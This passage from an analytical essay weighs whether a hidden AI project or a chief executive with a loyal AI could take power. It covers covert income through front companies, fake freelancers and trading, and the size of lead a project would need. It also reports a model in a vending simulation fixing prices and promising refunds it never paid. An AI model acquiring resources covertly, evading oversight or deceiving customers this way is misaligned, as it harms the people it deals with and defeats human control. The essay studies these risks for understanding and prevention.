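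The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming AIs don't seize control for themselves. If someone thought AI takeover had a 50 percent chance, the same guesses would imply an overall chance of 1 to 10 percent. The guesses cover every way a chief executive might do it, so the chance of events unfolding as they do in this story must be lower. The team thinks the probability is higher if it includes small groups as well as individuals. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of secret growth through front companies.

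Some readers doubted the political half of the story, in which slightly better advice and slightly more favorable news coverage make one man the ruler of a country where many others want the job. If the chief executive had one chance in a thousand without the AI's help, a tenfold improvement would still give him only about one chance in a hundred. The story is plausible only if the AI's political skill is far beyond any human's, or if the chief executive was already close to power.

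The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent this, and much more easily than it could prevent AIs from developing unwanted goals of their own. It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies. It wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including the chief executive, by the time AIs can conceal their goals. It also wants the AIs that companies use internally to follow the same published rules of behaviour as the ones they sell. The government in the story does not act until a few months after the loyalty is in place.

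### How the plans differ

| Work | Who is in control | What is hidden | Companies involved | When the secret comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | Three rebels and Mike, or perhaps only Mike | That the chairman is a computer | One shell company | Never, for most colonists |
| *Person of Interest* | The Machine | That Thornhill doesn't exist | A data-entry firm and several payphone companies | When the Machine tells its maker |
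| *Daemon* | A dead man's program | Which companies it controls | Hundreds of captured firms | Early, but the authorities cover it up |
| *Avogadro Corp* | ELOPe | That an AI is moving staff and money | Its own employer | When its developers get suspicious |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Sable | How capable it is and what it wants | Galvanic, its customers and many individuals | Too late to matter |
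| The chief executive scenario | The chief executive, or an AI he wrongly trusts | Whom the AI serves | One famous company | Gradually, after the 2028 election |

Front companies appear mainly when someone who has no legal standing, or who wants to stay hidden, has to own something openly for a long time. The Machine needs an office and a staff every day, so it needs a firm. ELOPe and the chief executive can already use a large company, and a new one would only give investigators something to find. Rules requiring companies to disclose their owners could therefore obstruct Thornhill or the Omegas, but not OpenBrain, whose ownership is ordinary.

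The plans also need secrecy for very different lengths of time. A project has to stay hidden until discovery can no longer stop it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive reaches that point in about a month, because the government and his rivals soon depend on an AI he already controls. The Omegas need years, because they have to wait for customers to buy films and voters to change their minds. Their commercial route to power may be the gentlest of these, but it also leaves the most time for something to go wrong.

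It is harder to judge who is in control than the table suggests. The AI Futures Project observes that, from outside, a chief executive who seizes power with a loyal AI looks the same as one being used by an AI that will later turn on him. He can't inspect the AI's goals any better than his rivals can, so he would need to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. The group hopes this risk might deter people like him. Budrys suspected much the same of Mike sixty years ago.

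### What a story can show

A story can show that a path to power is coherent, because its author has to decide where the money comes from, who signs the lease and why nobody calls the police, and a reader can check each answer. An essay that only warns of an AI "acquiring resources" gives the reader no such details to check. Yudkowsky and Soares had to give Sable, the AI in their story, a number of GPUs and some ways to pay for them, and readers can compare both with what real thieves and freelancers achieve.

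Readers can also find the weak steps in a story, often where the author has made things easy. In the Heinlein Society's *Heinlein Reader's Discussion Group* (2001), fans argued about whether Mike was such a convenience. Ahasuerus, a reader, had complained that the rebels effectively control the Moon as soon as Mike joins them, and that the rest is a show for the colonists and Earth. Bill, who led the discussion, replied that Mike only improved the odds and that the colonists freed themselves. Another participant thought Heinlein used Mike to keep the story simple, since a real revolution would involve thousands of important people.

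The same participant tested one step against history. He recalled reading that the plotters in the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut the telephone lines but forgot the data lines, which computer staff used to help coordinate the resistance. Heinlein's idea that whoever controls communications has a great advantage was therefore reasonable even without an AI. The example doesn't make a self-aware telephone exchange any more likely.

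A story can't show how probable its events are, because the author chooses what happens. Hertling wrote *Avogadro Corp* after someone challenged him to describe how an AI could be born. In *the lost kickstarter campaign*, Hertling (2014) called the result a "plausible extrapolation from known programming techniques". Every technique in the book may be plausible, but that is little evidence of how likely a company is to lose control of its email software. A novel in which the finance department caught ELOPe in its first week would be just as plausible.

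Several similar stories also don't count as several pieces of evidence. The publicity for *Avogadro Corp* compares it to *Daemon*, and the chief executive scenario takes its dates and pace from *AI 2027* and draws heavily on Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups. If six authors agree that a hidden AI would hire people who don't know whom they work for, the plan may be good, or the authors may have read the same books.

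Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. In a coda to the Sable story, they explain that its events are illustrations and that only the ending is a prediction. They compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human, where people can predict the winner without being able to predict the moves. But people can predict that Stockfish will win because it has a long record of victories, and no AI has a record of taking over a civilisation. Confidence in the story's ending therefore has to come from the arguments in the rest of the book.

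The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the book relies on vague theory, parables and the Sable story instead of evidence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the book's argument urgent but not well developed.

AI in Context retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video and changed what Sable can do. Yudkowsky and Soares had given Sable some abilities that current AIs lack, such as reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. The video's Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of existing AI and works as many separate copies, but the story still ends in disaster. AI in Context concluded that more capable versions of today's technology might be enough to create the danger. The video shows that the plot works without the more exotic abilities, but AI in Context also wrote the new ending, so the story is only limited evidence for that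 conclusion.

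## Could a hidden AI project earn money fast enough?

Tegmark's Omegas earn $1 million a day by their first Sunday, and Sable uses money from scams and freelance work to pay for stolen time on other people's chips. Whether a real project could do as well depends more on how much money is available to strangers than on how clever its AI is.

Whether a project could earn money fast enough also depends on what it wants to buy. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, reportedly spent about 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, on the computer cluster that the AI company DeepSeek later started with. A project earning the Omegas' $1 million a day could afford a similar cluster after five months, while one earning $10,000 a day would need about forty years.

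### Market capacity

Market capacity limits ordinary sellers as much as it limits the gambler who bets through her friends. A baker might have a machine that makes perfect bread for almost nothing. If her village eats 500 loaves a day at £2 each, she can never take more than £1,000 a day there, however many loaves the machine can make. To sell all 500 she has to undercut the other bakers, who then lower their own prices, so she ends up with less than £1,000. By then the whole village is talking about her. She can open a shop in the next village or start making cakes, but that takes time and somebody has to run the shop.

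Demand also limits a secret AI project's income. Its AI makes labour very cheap, but customers don't spend more just because their supplier has become more efficient. Income rises steeply until the project reaches the limit of its first market, and then grows only as fast as the project can enter new ones. The limit is low for piecework, where customers have a fixed number of small jobs. It is much higher for a film, which can be sold to millions of people. In share trading, income is limited because each purchase pushes up the price of the next one.

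### How much money was there on Mechanical Turk?

Two studies from about the time Tegmark wrote his story let us estimate how much the Omegas could have earned on MTurk, their first market. In *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) estimated the number of workers with a method that ecologists use for wild animals. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The smaller the marked share, the larger the estimated population.

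Difallah and colleagues used a survey in place of traps. It paid five cents and was posted every 15 minutes for 28 months. In April 2015, 2,812 people answered it. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of them had also answered in April. If everyone were equally likely to answer, there would be 2,812 × 2,828 ÷ 593 workers, or about 13,400. But people who use the site every day are more likely to be counted in both months than people who visit a few times a year, so this figure is too low. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that there were 100,000 to 200,000 workers, with about 2,450 available at any given time.

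For *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) used a browser plugin to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The average worker made $3.13 to $3.48 an hour, depending on how the researchers counted overlapping tasks and the gaps between tasks. The median worker made only about $2 an hour, and 4 percent made more than the US minimum wage of $7.25.

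If 2,450 people are working at any given time for $3.13 to $3.48 an hour, together they earn $184,000 to $205,000 a day. The 2,450 figure is shaky, though, because the survey admitted only one person every 15 minutes, or at most 2,880 in a 30-day month. It could hardly have produced a much larger figure however busy the site was.

A second estimate uses the earnings data instead of this number. The average worker in Hara and colleagues' data earned $95.96 over about 70 days, or $1.38 a day. For 100,000 to 200,000 workers, that comes to $138,000 to $276,000 a day. This is probably too high, because people who install a tool to track their wages are likely to work more than most workers.

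So the whole marketplace probably paid its workers between $100,000 and $300,000 a day, and the Omegas' $1 million was several times that. Prometheus could do only about half of the task categories, so a realistic ceiling is closer to $100,000. Pew Research Center reported an average of 1,278 active requesters, as MTurk called its customers, per day in 2015. To supply $1 million a day, each would have had to spend an average of almost $800 a day on the Omegas alone.

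This mistake has little effect on the plot. The Omegas spent most of one day's $1 million on their first film, so at $100,000 a day they would have had to save for about ten days. They could also have moved on to larger marketplaces such as Upwork, where customers spent about $4 billion in 2024, or $11 million a day, on longer freelance jobs such as design and programming. However, the Omegas would have been far more conspicuous on MTurk than Tegmark suggests, because they would have been doing half of all the work on the site.

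### Workers who are not who they say they are

North Korea has run a hidden workforce on roughly the scale of the Omegas' first business. Thousands of its programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities, and the state keeps most of their wages. Sanctions forbid companies to employ them. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2024 that about 3,000 of these workers were abroad and 1,000 were in North Korea, and that they brought in an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year, or $700,000 to $1.6 million a day.

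In a December 2024 indictment covering part of the operation, US prosecutors accused 14 North Koreans of running two companies, in China and Russia, whose IT workers earned at least $88 million in about six years. There were at least 130 of these workers, so the average was about $113,000 per worker per year, close to the target of $10,000 a month that prosecutors said managers had set. US agencies warned in 2022 that a single worker could earn over $300,000 a year, sometimes by holding several jobs at once.

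The scheme also needed people in the United States. Christina Chapman kept dozens of laptops at her house in Arizona. Employers had sent them to what they thought were American staff, but the workers logged in from abroad. Her part of the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 American companies and took in more than $17 million. FBI agents searched her house in 2023, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

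Employers have caught some of the workers themselves. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The engineer's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4's security software detected someone loading malware within hours of the new laptop being switched on. A worker who had just done the job might have lasted much longer.

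This is the strongest evidence that a secret AI project could earn money fast enough. Thousands of people together earned about $1 million a day for years, and the business continued even after some of them were discovered. Employers were often satisfied with the work, so they had no reason to look into who was doing it. An AI could do the same around the clock, and it wouldn't need a salary.

But the scarce part of the North Korean scheme was believable identities, not labour. At $113,000 a year per job, earning $1 million a day takes about 3,200 jobs, and each one needs a believable person with a bank account, a work history and somewhere to receive a laptop. AI makes the interviews easier, but it doesn't supply a physical address like the house in Arizona. The scheme also took years to build, while the Omegas had a weekend. And North Korea can keep going after being caught because American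 police can't reach its managers. If investigators traced one false employee to a team in California, they could arrest the whole team and seize the AI.

### Trading

Financial markets avoid much of this difficulty. A trader needs one account instead of thousands of identities and doesn't have to attract customers, and there is far more money in shares than in piecework. The best evidence of how much a secret method can earn comes from Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund company started by the mathematician Jim Simons. Its Medallion fund trades by computer, and the company has guarded its methods for decades. Medallion returned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman.

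If a fund earned 66 percent a year for 31 years and reinvested everything, $1 million would grow to $6.7 trillion. Renaissance's Medallion fund didn't come near this because the company limits its size. The fund's strategies stop working if it trades too much, so Renaissance pays out profits to keep it at around $10 billion. Renaissance also closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993, later bought out the remaining ones, and now runs it almost entirely for its own staff.

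A buyer pushes a share's price up while still buying. As a rule of thumb, traders estimate the price change by multiplying the share's normal daily movement by the square root of the order's fraction of that day's trading. Suppose a share usually moves 2 percent a day and investors trade $100 million of it. A $1 million order is 1 percent of the trading, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the order moves the price by about 0.2 percent. A $4 million order moves it by about 0.4 percent.

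Now suppose an AI knows that the share is about to rise by 0.5 percent. On an order of size Q, it makes roughly

Q × (0.5% − 2% × √(Q ÷ $100 million)).

The profit peaks at about $4,600, with an order of $2.8 million. An order of $6.25 million pushes the price up by the full 0.5 percent, so the AI earns nothing. More capital doesn't raise the profit, since the fund can already afford the $2.8 million order.

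Better forecasts raise profits more than proportionally. If the AI foresees a rise of 1 percent, the best order is $11 million and the profit is $37,000, eight times the profit from foreseeing a rise of half a percent. Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on only 50.75 percent of its trades. That leaves a lot of room for a better forecaster, if markets are that predictable, so Medallion's size is a poor guide to the most that any AI could earn. But the $11 million order would be a ninth of the day's trading in that share, and the traders on the other side would soon wonder who kept beating them.

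Renaissance itself found it hard to earn similar returns with more money. In 2005 it opened another fund, for outsiders, which held shares for longer and so could be much larger. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76 percent while this fund lost about 20 percent.

Two-thirds of $10 billion a year is about $18 million a day, which would pay for a good deal of covert conversion. But a project that starts small would need a long time to reach that income. At a return of 66 percent a year, money doubles every 16 months, and $1 million takes almost 14 years to become $1 billion. To reach $1 billion in one year, the fund would have to grow by 78 percent every month.

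#### DeepMind's attempt

DeepMind, Google's AI company and one of the world's best AI laboratories, has tried something like this. In December 2015 its head, Demis Hassabis, met a team from BlackRock, the largest asset manager, to discuss using AI for financial trading. The two sides planned a project called DeepTick. DeepMind later decided to go on alone and put more than 20 researchers and engineers on the work, which the public did not hear about for years.

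According to someone who knew the project, its AI sometimes beat the market in simulations. But former employees said that financial markets proved too complicated even for AI, and three people said Hassabis was more interested in other things. Nobody seems to have made a dramatic decision to stop the project, which one person said "fizzled out".

Beating the market in a simulation is weak evidence of success, since old prices can't fully show how other traders would have reacted to the new orders. The project's failure is also weak evidence that AI can't profit from trading. DeepMind's AI at the time could play Go better than anyone but couldn't read a newspaper, and a project with 20 people and a distracted boss might fail for reasons that have nothing to do with markets. Still, the failure suggests that a large lead in AI research doesn't automatically produce trading profits, since DeepMind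 had one of the largest leads anyone has had and continued to depend on Google's money.

#### How a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek

High-Flyer made money in the markets first and built a leading AI later. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer from Zhejiang University, founded the fund with former classmates in the mid-2010s, and it used machine learning to choose shares. By 2021 it managed over 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion. It spent part of its income on computers for its trading research, including a cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2023 Liang used the fund's money, chips and people to start DeepSeek, which had no outside investors.

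In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Most investors had paid so little attention to the company that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

This is the closest real case to the hedge fund that TRIZ-Ingenieur imagined in the comments on Grace's summary, and it shows that trading can pay for an AI laboratory close to the frontier. But High-Flyer wasn't a front company. Liang's role was public, DeepSeek published its research, and anyone could download its models. The fund also got rich mainly by managing other people's money. If it charged a 1 percent fee on 100 billion yuan, it would collect 1 billion yuan a year, enough for the big cluster, even in a year when its trades made nothing. A secret project could grow much faster this way than by reinvesting its own profits, but it would have to persuade clients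 to hand over billions, and clients usually want to know who is managing their money.

High-Flyer apologised to its investors at the end of 2021 after heavy losses, and the amount of money it managed shrank. The company took about eight years to get from its first fund to founding DeepSeek, which is quick for a company but very slow on the timescale of an intelligence explosion.

A developer could make money faster by trading on its knowledge of a coming breakthrough, as Bostrom suggests. Someone who foresaw the reaction to R1 could have made a fortune betting against Nvidia. But prices move only once investors hear the news, so a secret project couldn't profit from its own breakthrough this way without revealing it. It could still trade ahead of another company's announcement.

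### What can AI earn by working?

The North Korean programmers are human and Medallion's computers do only one thing, so neither shows whether a general AI could earn a living as Prometheus does, by taking on whatever work is available. For a long time nobody could test this, but in *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test that comes close. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and collected 240 projects, such as a small computer game, an architectural plan, an animated advertisement or a data analysis. Each project included the client's instructions, the files given to the freelancer, and the finished work.

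These jobs are much larger than the ones on MTurk. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare their work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train their models on them.

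In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Public AI has gone from almost useless as an independent freelancer to doing two in five of these jobs well enough to be paid.

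To earn $1 million a day at $633 a project, an AI would have to complete about 1,600 projects every day. If it succeeded as often as Fable 5.2, it would have to attempt more than 3,800, and most of its clients would be disappointed. It would do better to choose only jobs it was good at, as Prometheus did. If it also took as long as a human freelancer to avoid suspicion, it would have about 5,700 projects under way at once, which would require thousands of fake freelancers, slightly more than the whole North Korean workforce.

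Those freelancers would need reputations as well. The people who sold their work to Mazeika and colleagues had done an average of 89 earlier jobs each. A new account with no reviews has to start with small jobs at low prices, and even an AI that works much faster than a person would need time to collect reviews. The index doesn't measure how hard it is to build a reputation. It also excludes projects in which the freelancer has to talk to the client or wait to see whether the work succeeded, so a score of 41 percent doesn't mean that AI could take over 41 percent of the freelance market.

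#### Running a shop

Anthropic tested an AI's commercial sense more directly in 2025, when it worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, on Project Vend. Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people carried the goods. The shop started with about $1,000 and had less than $800 after a month.

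Claudius was too accommodating, and employees repeatedly talked it into discounts. After one asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, Claudius began stocking tungsten cubes and selling them at a loss. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which newer versions of Claude ran the shop with better tools and a second AI as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. The AI boss was little help because it was about as generous as Claudius. Making Claudius follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more. Claudius was still easy to fool, and Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away nearly everything,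 including a PlayStation.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench, in which an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, partly by agreeing on prices with its competitors and promising customers refunds it didn't pay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on the test at its high effort setting rather than the maximum one, so more thinking doesn't always increase profit.

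Growing $500 to $8,000 in a year takes four doublings, or one every three months. Prometheus doubled its money every eight hours, but a vending machine has a tiny market, and even a superintelligent owner could sell only so much from it. The real shop is better evidence of how an AI handles people who try to cheat it, which a secret project's AI would have to do. In 2025, a model that was excellent at programming could still be a terrible shopkeeper, so a lead in mathematics or software might not mean a lead in business.

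### How long would the profits last?

A hidden project can charge roughly what its customers would have to pay for the next best alternative. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a design that the hidden AI can make for $20 worth of compute. The project can charge $190 and keep $170. If a company then releases a public model that makes the same design for $25, customers will no longer pay much more than $25, and the project keeps about $5. The hidden AI is as good as before, but almost all of the profit is gone because it depended on the AI's lead over public models.

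Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect with autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of a set of jobs falls if the buyer always uses the cheapest method that works, human or AI. For example, if two jobs cost $200 and $800 when people do them, and an AI can do the first for $10 but can't do the second, the total falls from $1,000 to $810, and autoflation is 19 percent. The buyer saves $190, which is the most profit a secret AI project could have made on the first job while it alone had the AI.

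Public AI has been catching up quickly. Suppose a secret AI could pass 80 percent of the projects in the index, including all those that public models pass. In October 2025, the best public agent passed 2.5 percent, so the secret AI would have been the only one able to do another 77.5 percent. By November 2026, with its abilities unchanged, the share it could do without competition from public AI would have halved to 38.7 percent.

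The models also get cheaper. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, its later Claude Opus 5 was cheaper to run and better at many tasks. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in November the company improved its strongest public model and cut the price by 20 percent, from $50 to $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). A hidden project selling work in competition with these models has to lower its prices each time, and it doesn't know when the next release is coming.

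A team that built Prometheus today could not start on MTurk, because Amazon has closed it. According to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026), a page advertising a replacement, Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the site for good on 30 September. Amazon gave no specific reason. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) describes how the marketplace lost ground to newer companies that recruit people to train AI models, and to AI itself. A 2023 study found that 46 percent of MTurk's workers were using AI to do their tasks, so many were already openly following the Omegas' business plan for their own profit.

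The length of the lead therefore matters as much as the daily income. A project that earns $1 million a day for six months ends up with about $180 million, slightly more than the price of High-Flyer's cluster. To have billions by then, it must either find markets ten or a hundred times larger, as the Omegas did with films, or keep improving its AI fast enough to stay ahead of every public release. The leading AI companies take in billions by selling openly, without having to create fake freelancers.

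Trading profits can last longer, because a trader never has to sell the method or show it to anyone. The Medallion fund has kept its advantage for more than thirty years while computers, data and rival funds got better. But other funds can buy public AI. If they use it to find the same mistakes in share prices, those mistakes disappear, and the hidden project has to profit from whatever the public models still miss.

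## How large a lead would it need, and why hide it instead of selling?

A hidden project earns well only while its AI is far ahead of anything on sale. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark gives the Omegas a huge lead from the start, and nobody comes close to them for years. Robin Hanson's main criticism of the book was that technology seldom gives one team such a large and lasting lead.

His 2017 review on Overcoming Bias identifies the assumptions behind the Omegas' lead. One small team finds a fairly simple design that makes a computer better at thinking in general and then able to learn almost any job with modest data and hardware. The team keeps the design secret, and no other group is close to finding it. In most technologies, by contrast, progress has been gradual and the front-runner has had only a modest lead.

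Hanson also doubted that thinking is such a general skill. Students mostly learn particular things, and they struggle with an exam question that differs slightly from last month's lecture. The closest precedent he could find was early humans learning to talk, reason and copy one another, who needed roughly a million years to take over. Tegmark had argued that if one team found a way to grow much faster and kept it secret long enough, nobody could catch up. Hanson replied that this is little help in judging whether any team will find one.

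Nine years later, Hanson looks right about rivals and hardware but less right about generality. The same AI models now write software, prove theorems and do freelance design work. But their developers needed enormous amounts of computing, and several companies built such models at about the same time.

### Could AI research widen the gap?

Hanson's pattern comes from technologies that people improved. An AI that improves AI might break it, because the project with the best AI would also have the best researchers. Suppose two projects each double their AI's ability every month, and one is three months ahead. Its AI is always eight times as capable as the other's. If progress speeds up until both double every week, a three-month lead amounts to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000. Bostrom made a similar point in the chapter that Grace summarised. The leading projects in his historical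 examples were a few months to a few years ahead, and in a fast enough takeoff, a project that starts slightly behind could end up far behind.

AI has already begun to speed up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

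A faster pace widens the gap only if competitors don't speed up too. A company that works at double speed for a year gains a year on a rival that stays at the old pace, but gains nothing if the rival also doubles its speed. A hidden project that keeps its AI to itself would avoid speeding up anyone else, but it would need to speed up much more than a large company to benefit as much. A company that does a third of the world's AI research at twice the normal pace produces as much as everyone else combined, provided everyone else stays at the normal pace. A team that does a thousandth of the research would have to work at 999 times the normal pace to do the same.

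#### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, argued that a project could win without doing more research than the rest of the world. He considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, which is a "soft" takeoff because progress accelerates over years, not days. He judged that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

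To see how a company could get that far ahead, suppose every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. If one company has 50 secret discoveries and its closest rival has 30, the first is 20 ahead. The rest of the world might publish hundreds more, but that doesn't help the rival catch up, because both companies can use them.

Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, since people would still do most of the spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also expected investors or a parent company to support an AI project for about five years while it kept its discoveries off the market. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

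He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If a company is 300 discoveries ahead and its rivals make 100 a year, they need three years to catch up. If research becomes ten times faster, they make 1,000 a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would have to hoard 3,000 discoveries. The lead stays the same length only if every project relies entirely on its own work. If a company gets 90 percent of its ideas from published research, its lead will shrink quickly.

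A reader asked whether power might depend on how many discoveries a project is ahead by, rather than how many months, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. He still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. One of today's largest AI companies could be doing that much, but a small team in a rented office is very unlikely to be.

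### How far ahead is anyone now?

Outsiders can't tell how many months apart the leading companies' private models are, but public evidence suggests the race is close. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that one early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to OpenAI's new model for programming but was very impressed by how well OpenAI's model operated a computer. Google's latest model, Neon, gained customers within days of its release in late November 2026, and Amazon's first open model was also well received.

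The gap was larger on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 passed about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra. But Astra tied with Opus 5.5, so one company can be well ahead on a useful test without being a whole generation ahead overall.

The lead in revenue has also changed hands quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, describes how Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of ability, but the change does show that a company may not stay first for long.

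A secret project would have to be ahead of other companies' unreleased models as well as the public ones, a problem the Omegas didn't have. A team that compares its AI with the best product on sale might believe it is four months ahead when it is behind two companies that haven't released their latest work. If it then starts an expensive plan to buy up newspapers, its apparent lead could disappear with the next product launch.

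### Christiano's estimate

In a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 reading group, Paul Christiano estimated that a small AI team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

With a 10,000-fold gain, the team's $1 billion would achieve as much as $10 trillion spent elsewhere. World output was about $80 trillion in 2014, so the team would still produce only about an eighth as much as the world economy, which Christiano called a modest fraction. To equal the rest of the world, it would need a gain of about 80,000-fold. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would achieve as much as $1 trillion spent elsewhere, less than the roughly $1.8 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces in 2014.

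The leading AI companies are now much larger than Christiano's team. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in three months (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or $70 billion a year at that rate. The world economy has also grown, to about $120 trillion, and military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024. The table shows the productivity gain that projects of different sizes would need. The middle row is for a project that spends $1 million a day, which is what the Omegas earn on MTurk.

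| Project | Yearly budget | To match military spending | To match an eighth of world output | To match all world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's team, 2014 | $1 billion | 1,800 times | 10,000 times | 80,000 times |
| A project on the Omegas' first income, 2026 | $365 million | 7,400 times | 41,000 times | 330,000 times |
| A company like Anthropic, 2026 | $70 billion | 40 times | 210 times | 1,700 times |

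A project small enough to hide therefore needs an enormous gain, since projects that could manage with less are very hard to keep secret. For example, on 25 August 2026, Anthropic made agreements worth up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, an AI computing supplier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) reports that Nscale described them in a public filing on 18 September. Even if Anthropic had wanted to keep its plans quiet, its supplier would have revealed them in less than four weeks.

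#### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation treats the budget as fixed, but a project that makes money can reinvest it. Growing from $1 billion to $10 trillion takes a little over 13 doublings. This would take eight months at the rate the Omegas' animation revenue grew, doubling every 18 days, and 18 years at the Medallion fund's return of 66 percent a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together increased their annualised revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, doubling about every four and a half months (You and Bye). Even if a hidden project could keep up this record pace, it would need about five years, and its AI would have to stay ahead of everyone else's the whole time.

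Diego Caleiro, a reading group participant, objected that a project doesn't need to dominate the whole economy. Controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and the project could also steal what it couldn't earn. Christiano doubted that theft would work, because he thought governments were much more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets than the company was to rob everyone else without serious consequences.

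Kokotajlo suggested an easier route in his review. Christiano had accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting, with the help of advanced technology and perhaps "some skullduggery". In most of his scenarios, AIs that the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company. This political route is much closer to the Omegas' plan, and Christiano's figures don't measure it. How hard it is to control a government this way depends on how persuadable its voters and officials are, which has little to do with the size of its army.

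Christiano also acknowledged that the value of a company's assets could change suddenly. If the ability to do AI research went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He considered this unlikely, particularly if people saw the change coming. Secrecy matters in these scenarios because a project that hides its AI also keeps others from realising how much their own chips and researchers are worth.

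### Why inventors usually sell

Christiano expected a small group with a new technology to sell or lease it, because a technology becomes more useful the more widely people use it. For example, a farmer might develop a seed that adds $1,000 a year to the profit from each hectare. If she kept it secret and planted it on her own 100 hectares, she would make an extra $100,000 a year. If she licensed it to the owners of a million hectares for $250 a hectare, she would make $250 million. To earn that much in secret, she would have to buy 250,000 hectares through companies nobody connects with her, and she would have to pay for the land before the first harvest.

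Christiano thought this would usually hold even in wartime, when selling a technology might strengthen an enemy. Allies have reason to share what they know, so he expected coalitions to grow until at most a handful of competing groups remained. A secret project that shares with no one has to make up for all the help it turns down.

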